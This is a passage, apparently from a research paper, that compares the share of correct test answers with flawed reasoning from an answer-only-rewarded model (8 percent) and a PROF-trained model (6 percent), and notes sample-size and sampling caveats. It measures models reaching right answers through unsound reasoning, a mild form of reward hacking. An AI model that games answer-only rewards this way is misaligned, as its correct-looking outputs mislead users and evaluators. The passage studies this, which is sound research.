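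The judge found flawed reasoning in 8 percent of correct test answers from the trained answer-only model and 6 percent from the trained PROF model. A difference of this size would need about 1,250 audited answers from each model to reach the usual level of statistical significance. The fall from 26.3 to 8 percent is much larger and fits the view that answer-only rewards can improve reasoning. However, the 26.3 percent figure comes from a separate sample of 2,000 solutions, so part of the fall may reflect different questions rather than training.
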